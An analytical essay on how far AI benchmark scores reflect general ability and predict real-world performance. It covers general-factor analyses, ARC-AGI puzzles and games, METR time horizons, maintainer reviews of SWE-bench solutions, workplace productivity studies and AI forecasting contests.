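Each benchmark has a weight, even though nobody sets it by hand. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, it would count about twice as much. A collection with many mathematics benchmarks therefore favors models that are good at mathematics. A benchmark also has more influence when a model's score on it is closer to 50%. With a slope of 4, raising capability by 0.1 raises the predicted score by about 10 points near 50%, but by only about 2 points near 95%. Saturated benchmarks thus lose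 influence automatically, which is an advantage over a fixed average.

The method assumes that one number is enough, so producing one is not evidence for a general ability. A better check is how well that number reproduces the scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71% of the variance on average. Some errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse.

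The estimated pace of progress didn't depend much on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. When they repeatedly left out random benchmarks, the estimate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of cases. They also found that models looked 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks for which leading developers publish scores than on other benchmarks. That difference is equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but it could easily be due to chance.

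A single scale is much better at separating old models from new ones than at ranking the leaders. Suppose that a general factor explains 79% of the variance in scores on a benchmark across all models, and that abilities specific to the benchmark explain the other 21%. If the leading models are only a quarter as spread out on the general factor, its variance among them shrinks to a sixteenth, from 79 to about 5, while the benchmark-specific variance stays at 21. The general factor then explains only 5 / 26, or about 19%, of the variance among the leaders. This may be why Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index despite coming first on only three of its nine benchmarks.

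### One ability, or many that improve together?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

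Scores on different tests can correlate even if no single ability underlies them. Krakauer cites a theory that Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, in which each test draws on a sample from a large pool of small, independent skills. Suppose there are 100 skills, all equally important, and each test uses 60 of them. Two tests chosen at random would share 36 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 36 / 60 = 0.6. A factor analysis of many such tests would find a strong general factor, even though there is no general ability.

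Release date can have a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks with sparse results spread over many years will correlate more strongly, because models released years apart score differently on almost any task. But release date alone probably can't explain all the agreement. If it explained half the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks, and nothing else connected them, their correlation would be √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79. On the same rough assumption, benchmarks would still correlate at (0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.58 among models released at the same time.

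Shared training practices are harder to rule out. Developers prepare most language models for the same well-known benchmarks, but this is unlikely to be the main reason that rankings on different benchmarks agree. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models the same practice before each test, the rankings became more similar across benchmarks. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of web text, which could still be a cause. Nobody has tested this by training a large set of models on deliberately separate material.

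Epoch AI's principal component analysis of its benchmark data provides evidence for the contingent explanation. The largest component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks listed for it. The second component, the "Claudiness" in the article's title, gave high scores to models that were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently did not extend fully to mathematics. The second component was only borderline significant, and the article presents it as weak evidence.

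If developers are specializing more, the general factor should weaken over time. Krakauer reports that its share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. But the later figure comes from only four models. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the largest dimension must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, which weakens correlations by itself. The decline may be real, but these figures are very little evidence for it.

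Even if size and date account for much of the general factor, it can still reflect real progress. Among children aged 5 to 15, reading, arithmetic and running speed are correlated, mainly because older children are better at all three. Adjusting for age would remove most of the correlation, but 15-year-olds would still read better and run faster than 5-year-olds. Similarly, a newer model may do better on twelve benchmarks because its developer used more computation, better data and better training methods. Zhu points out that adjusting for date removes this real improvement along with any other effect of time.

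A general factor doesn't show that improving one ability will improve another. Reading ability and running speed are correlated across children of different ages, but teaching a child to read doesn't make the child run faster. Similarly, a high composite score is good evidence that a model is better than its predecessors at most of what the benchmarks cover. It is much weaker evidence that training the model to write better code will also make it better at law, or that it will do well at a kind of work that none of the benchmarks include.

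## Does success on narrow tasks show broad ability?

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned much of its skill by playing against itself, but it could only play Go. People had expected broader ability because strong human players have a good memory, patience and a talent for planning, which they can use elsewhere, but a machine can win without any ability that is useful outside the game.

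People also infer broad ability from exam results. Someone who passes a law exam can probably also follow a client's story and notice when a contract is missing a page. The exam doesn't test these abilities, but nearly everyone who passes it has them. A language model learned in a different way, so its pass is weaker evidence that it has them too. Its score still shows how well it answers such questions, so the subtitle of the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) goes too far in calling the use of human ability tests for AI "fundamentally misleading". Correlations between benchmarks suggest that a model with a high score may have other abilities as well, but researchers have to establish this for models rather than assume it because it is true of people.

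### Dreyfus, Raji and Chollet

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to treating every early success as a step toward human-level intelligence. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he repeats a comparison by his brother Stuart, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims to be making progress toward the moon. Each branch does bring the monkey closer, but the method stops working at the top of the tree. This is a good objection to extrapolating from a rising score alone, but it doesn't help anyone tell in advance which methods will stall. The hand-written rules that Dreyfus first criticized did stall, while the neural networks that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 led, after many changes, to today's language models.

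In their 2021 paper on the "everything in the whole wide world" benchmark, Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tests, can't stand for vision or language in general, because particular people chose a finite set of items for particular reasons. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in the children's book that gave the paper its title. The museum is supposed to contain everything, but after many rooms Grover, a Sesame Street character, reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

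A benchmark can't prove general ability because there is no list of all the tasks that intelligence might involve, so designers can't draw a random sample of them as a pollster does with voters. Success on many different tasks can still be evidence of general ability. Raji and colleagues recommend that designers test narrower abilities and describe them accurately.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes a system's skill from how efficiently it acquires that skill. If two people play a new card game equally well, but one needed 5 practice hands and the other 5,000, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. A fair comparison must also account for what each knew beforehand and how much the test differs from the practice. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any single task,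 so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of how the system would cope with an unfamiliar one.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one simple puzzle, the first grid has green outlines on a black background, and in the second, every closed outline is filled with yellow. Outlines with gaps stay empty, so the solver must work out from a handful of examples that only closed outlines get filled. The puzzles don't use language or specialist knowledge, and each has its own rule.

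The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, and that the best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%. The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, then released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the winning score on that version as 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

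These scores turned out to be weaker evidence of general learning than Chollet had hoped. A model can generate puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful attempts, millions of times. The Foundation believes that leading models had this kind of practice, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, yet the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

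Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, higher than the previous year's winning score. The model is tiny by current standards, so a respectable score on these puzzles doesn't require broad ability.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and then win. The games have several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games should help less.

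The score rewards efficiency. For each level that the model completes,

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²,

with a cap for models that beat the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it gets 25%. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the first level contributes only a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished just the first level of every game, at human efficiency, would score 6.7%.

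In March the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it was failing even the introductory levels or solving them very inefficiently. The Foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

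### One model, two scores

OpenAI was puzzled in July 2026 when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the private games. It found that the official test setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI ran the public games with two features it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning between turns and one that summarizes a long record instead of cutting it.

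According to The Decoder, the Foundation replied that it uses one standard setup to keep the comparison fair. By September it was publishing scores from both the standard setup, which gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and its "provider adapter", which allows features like OpenAI's.

| Model | Games | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
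| GPT-6 Astra | Private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Private | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Private | 81.2% | not given |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows come from Faisal. Mowshowitz (2026) had given Claude Fable 5.2 a slightly lower standard score of 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. With either figure, Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra when both use the standard setup, even though GPT-6.2 Astra has the perfect score.

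In two comparisons under much the same conditions, GPT-6 Astra scored more than 50 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With retained reasoning and summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% to the software around the model. That fairly explains the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, but not the rise since July.

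The better setup depends on the purpose. A company choosing a model will use it with its normal features, so the adapted score is more relevant. The Foundation thinks a future general intelligence should manage in the standard setup too, by deciding for itself what to write down. GPT-6 Astra's standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its effort setting, while its adapted scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. The standard setup therefore seems to measure note-taking as well as the ability to work out a game.

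### Did the models learn to learn?

The rise from under 1% to 100% in eight months has two plausible explanations. One is that the models became much better at working out unfamiliar situations. GPT-6 Astra in the adapted setup used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, although the Foundation had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. It also invented a compact notation for each game to keep track of objects, rules and plans. Recall of particular games does not easily explain these results, because the games were private.

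The other explanation is that developers trained their models on similar games, which they could generate in large numbers once the format was public. The Foundation thinks they did this with the earlier puzzles. It tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard, but it can't see what a closed model trained on. The score counts only the actions a model takes during the test, so a model that had already played a million similar games would look like a fast learner, even though those games count as experience under Chollet's definition. People also have experience of video games before the test, but much less of it.

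A system can score well on a test because it was designed for that test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the ARC-AGI-3 competition from a compressed open-source model. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard setup on the official leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices. The system did not train on the test games, so it had to learn their rules as it played, but its designer knew what kind of test it would face.

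Software designed for known games can fail on others. The Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with software that researchers at Duke University had developed using three public games. On a variant of another game, the software raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On yet another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the software.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but outsiders can't tell how much each one contributes without the training data. The best evidence will come from the first scores on a new type of test, before developers have had time to prepare. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. The Foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about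 language models, calls the result impressive but says that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

### Easy questions and the reliability of models

Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, so a model that does research mathematics can still have trouble counting coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

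The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

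Much of this drop follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The stricter score therefore shows the practical effect of a small error rate more than it shows new weaknesses. At that error rate, a model reading 1,000 delivery labels without supervision would get about 30 wrong, which its user would notice.

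Models also fail these questions more often than they would fail a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses in tasks that are easy for people. The models' abilities are uneven in a way that would be very strange in a person, so a high score on hard problems doesn't show that a model can solve easy ones.

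### The case that general AI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further than the other critics and argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a "complex system", a living organism in a natural and social environment, whose behavior keeps changing in ways that depend on its history and context. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what the system does.

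Their formal argument relies on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over many individuals. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with $100 and has one win and one loss ends up with 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90. Over many rounds, almost everyone loses nearly everything, even though the average across players keeps growing.

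A machine-learning system's low error rate on its training data guarantees a low error rate on later data only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because it is not ergodic. They see benchmarks as fixed samples that can't test how a model handles change. They also cite the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified and selective publication on Chatbot Arena as reasons for doubt. They write that faulty benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence but don't show that it is impossible.

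They also reject the reply that a brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Such a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good answer to that reply, but a machine doesn't have to simulate a brain to do what a brain does, just as Deep Blue didn't need a model of Kasparov to beat him at chess.

The argument about changing data has a similar gap. A system with no guarantee of success on new data may still succeed, and people have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith believe that people can respond well to new situations without preparation and that machines can't. They predict that machines won't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", meaning text unlike anything the machines have learned from. Experiments can test these claims about machines.

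### Problems without an answer key

The essay is dated October 9, 2026. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given point can differ from a known estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

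Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed it, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Contamination can't explain this result, because there was no proof to memorize. A confident tone also can't get a flawed proof past a checker that accepts only valid steps. In both respects, a solved open problem is better evidence than a benchmark score. The result contradicts Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, at least for mathematics, unless "absent" means something much stronger than "new".

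It is less clear how much of the achievement belongs to the model. By Alpöge's account, as summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. There is no readable version yet, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

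News reports also seldom cover the problems that AI worked on for a month without progress, whereas a benchmark counts failures along with successes. One proof shows that a model can contribute at the highest level, but without the number of attempts we can't tell how often it does.

### What mathematics implies elsewhere

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they would concede mathematics to AI. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behavior explicit equations can capture, and a proof in Lean doesn't involve complex systems such as weather, customers or politics.

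In its March 2026 paper, the ARC Prize Foundation argued from experience with current models that they can automate work in a subject if their training covered it well enough and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics and much of programming meet both conditions. A model can make thousands of attempts, discard those that fail the check, and train on the rest. No such check exists for a school's timetable policy or a decision to close a factory, where the results take years to appear and people disagree about what counts as success.

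By OpenAI's own account in July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, yet scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's private games. Even with the better setup, it scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for an average person. Its success in mathematics did not bring average human performance in simple games, even though the games also give clear feedback.

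*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar gap. Given the same evidence, human participants correctly answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions about recent advances in AI research, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison provides little evidence about current models.

Still, limits of this kind have not lasted long. Within six months of the Foundation's paper, GPT-6 Astra had beaten the human baseline on the paper's games. Success in mathematics is good evidence that models will do well where answers are quick to check. In other areas, it is a reason to run new tests rather than assume how models will do, since the same general methods may carry over further than they have so far.

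### Profiles of ability

If a score on one task can't represent ability on others, an evaluator can report several scores. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can do. Performance ranges from "emerging" to "superhuman", with "competent" defined as at least the level of the median skilled adult. Each system is also classed as narrow or general, so AlphaGo can rank near the top for performance without counting as general. The scheme avoids the mistake people made when they took skill at chess as a sign of broad ability, but it doesn't specify which tests to use.

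*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and specifies tests for it. The tests cover ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, speed and the storage of long-term memories. Each ability is worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

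That contrast is more informative than the total. A company could use GPT-5 for calculations but would have to build additional software to use it for work that depends on remembering last month's conversations. In the total, 10 points for mathematics make up for a zero in memory. If the overall score were the lowest individual score instead, GPT-5 would have scored 0.

The choice of abilities is also questionable. The ten come from research on people, and when Ilić and Gignac tried to group language-model scores by a theory of this kind, the groups did not fit the data. Raji and colleagues' objection also applies, because ten sets of tests are still finite. Morris and colleagues' scheme has the opposite weakness. It lets evaluators choose the tests, so two evaluators could place the same model at different levels.

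A profile would be more useful if it also gave the test setup and the consistency of the answers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it could list the ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100% and 70.3%, each with its setup, and the 92.4% consistency on Humanity's First Exam. It should include a blank entry for each untested ability, so that readers don't infer that ability from the other scores.

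## Do benchmark scores predict performance outside the test?

To check whether a benchmark predicts performance outside the test, researchers have to compare its scores with an independent measure of that performance, such as how well the same models do a company's work. If the same AI judge grades both the benchmark and the work, a model that has learned to produce answers the judge rates highly will score well on both, and the benchmark will seem more predictive than it is.

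The comparison also needs many models. If the correlation is 0.57 across 10 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.88, so there may be no link. With 50 models, it runs from 0.35 to 0.73.

A benchmark should also predict better than something anyone can look up for free, such as a model's release date. Suppose scores correlate at 0.7 with success at work, and release date correlates at 0.8 with both. After adjustment for release date, the correlation between score and success is

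(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.17.

Most of the apparent link arose because newer models were better at both.

Noise has the opposite effect and can hide a real link:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome).

A modest correlation between benchmark scores and performance at work doesn't prove that a benchmark is poor, because outcomes at work are usually noisier than test scores, and noise lowers the observed correlation. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.8 and managers' ratings of the models' work have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.57.

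Few studies of AI come close to meeting these conditions. Most test whether one or a few models do as well at work as their benchmark scores suggest.

### METR's time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a score based on human working time. This score, the 50% time horizon, is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

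METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An agent then attempts every task six times. A program fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

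where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

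In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In METR's update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months would imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, but this calculation is rough and can't replace a fitted trend because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

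### Why longer horizons are harder to measure

Long tasks are expensive to create and to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks in January, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, so it needed harder ones.

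Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR revised its tasks in January, GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55% and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR also measured fewer models the second time.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every task's length also doubles every horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

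Doubling the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that most benchmarks have a similar problem, because they can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Time horizons at least have a meaningful unit, but a doubling may reflect a small improvement at one point on the scale and a large one at another.

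Work that no program can check is the hardest to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Still, METR now rates the designs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR expects trends for such work to remain difficult to establish because few people can judge it and they may disagree.

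### Would a maintainer merge the code?

Scores on checkable tasks can also overstate success if the check is less demanding than a colleague would be. In August 2025 METR published a small study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged none of the solutions ready to merge. The solutions often lacked documentation or adequate tests, or were poorly written. Even those that passed would have needed about 26 more minutes of work on average.

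METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) lists code quality and broken project conventions among the reasons.

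Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review human solutions that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR adjusted the figure of about half for this, so as not to blame the models for rejections that good human code would also have received.

These results show that a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can finish 80% of such tasks without help. The benchmark may still rank models correctly, since the order would stay the same if maintainers rejected half of every model's passing solutions. The agents had no chance to revise their code after a review, as human programmers normally do.

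### Tasks from real workplaces

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI published data comparing its agents' benchmark results with their success on tasks that its own researchers delegate to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the following success rates without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
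|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose sharply while benchmark scores were rising, so the benchmarks correctly indicated the direction of change. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

The agents performed much worse than the time horizons suggest. They succeeded on just under half of tasks of roughly 3 hours, while the best public models reach 50% success at up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, about nine times as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds larger gaps. The horizons Naam infers from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

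Some of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. The people it pays to do them are new to each project, whereas an OpenAI researcher knows the code and the purpose of the work. In METR's original study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve a few issues in METR's own code. If the same were true at OpenAI, a task that takes a researcher there 3 hours would count as at least 15 hours on METR's scale, and the ninefold gap could disappear.

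Naam's comparison at 80% is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as given, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible in this way. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the feasible ones (0.80 / 0.85). If its 80% horizon on feasible tasks is a fifth of its 50% horizon, then on METR's curve its 94% horizon is a twenty-fifth of its 50% horizon. The impossible tasks would therefore make its 80% horizon look five times shorter than it is on feasible tasks.

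The results are uneven under either explanation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A single horizon for "research tasks" would poorly predict performance on either kind of work.

### Programmers' output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a flood of obviously broken code. But the output target gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, and the reversal rate doesn't count code that works but is hard to maintain.

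Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a much smaller effect on finished products. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

A bottleneck could explain the difference. A release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what users complain about. If writing code takes a share p of the total work and becomes s times as fast, then

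new output / old output = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

A rise of 180% means s = 2.8. With p = 36%, output rises by 30%, as in the study. Even if writing code took no time, output would rise by only 56% until the other steps became faster. A model can therefore be as good at coding as its score suggests and still add little to the number of releases. The figures don't prove this happened, since some of the extra code may have been worth less.

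Neither study tests whether models with higher benchmark scores increase output more, because neither compares models with different scores. They measure the effect of using AI at all, which also depends on the task and on how people work. In a METR trial from early 2025, 16 experienced developers used models that already did well on coding benchmarks. They took 19% longer on tasks in familiar projects when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

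Such trials have become harder to run because developers now often have several agents working at once, which makes it difficult to tell how long any one task took. METR was dealing with this problem at the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared how much people achieved with two AI models. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a program that trains a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

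This design comes closer to testing predictive validity, because it compares different models and the outcome does not come from a benchmark. The newer model did help people more. But two models are too few to establish a correlation, the result could also have been predicted from release dates, and a program's running time is as easy to check as most benchmark answers.

### Forecasting contests

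Entrants in a forecasting contest answer questions about future events, such as whether a bill will pass by June. No one can have leaked the answers, and the outcome doesn't depend on a grader's taste. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests open to people and machines. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

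Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question between May and August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier.

If these are Metaculus's usual points, the gap on a yes-or-no question is

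100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots 49%, the professionals lead by 20 points on that question. A lead of 0.26 points would mean 60% against 59.8%.

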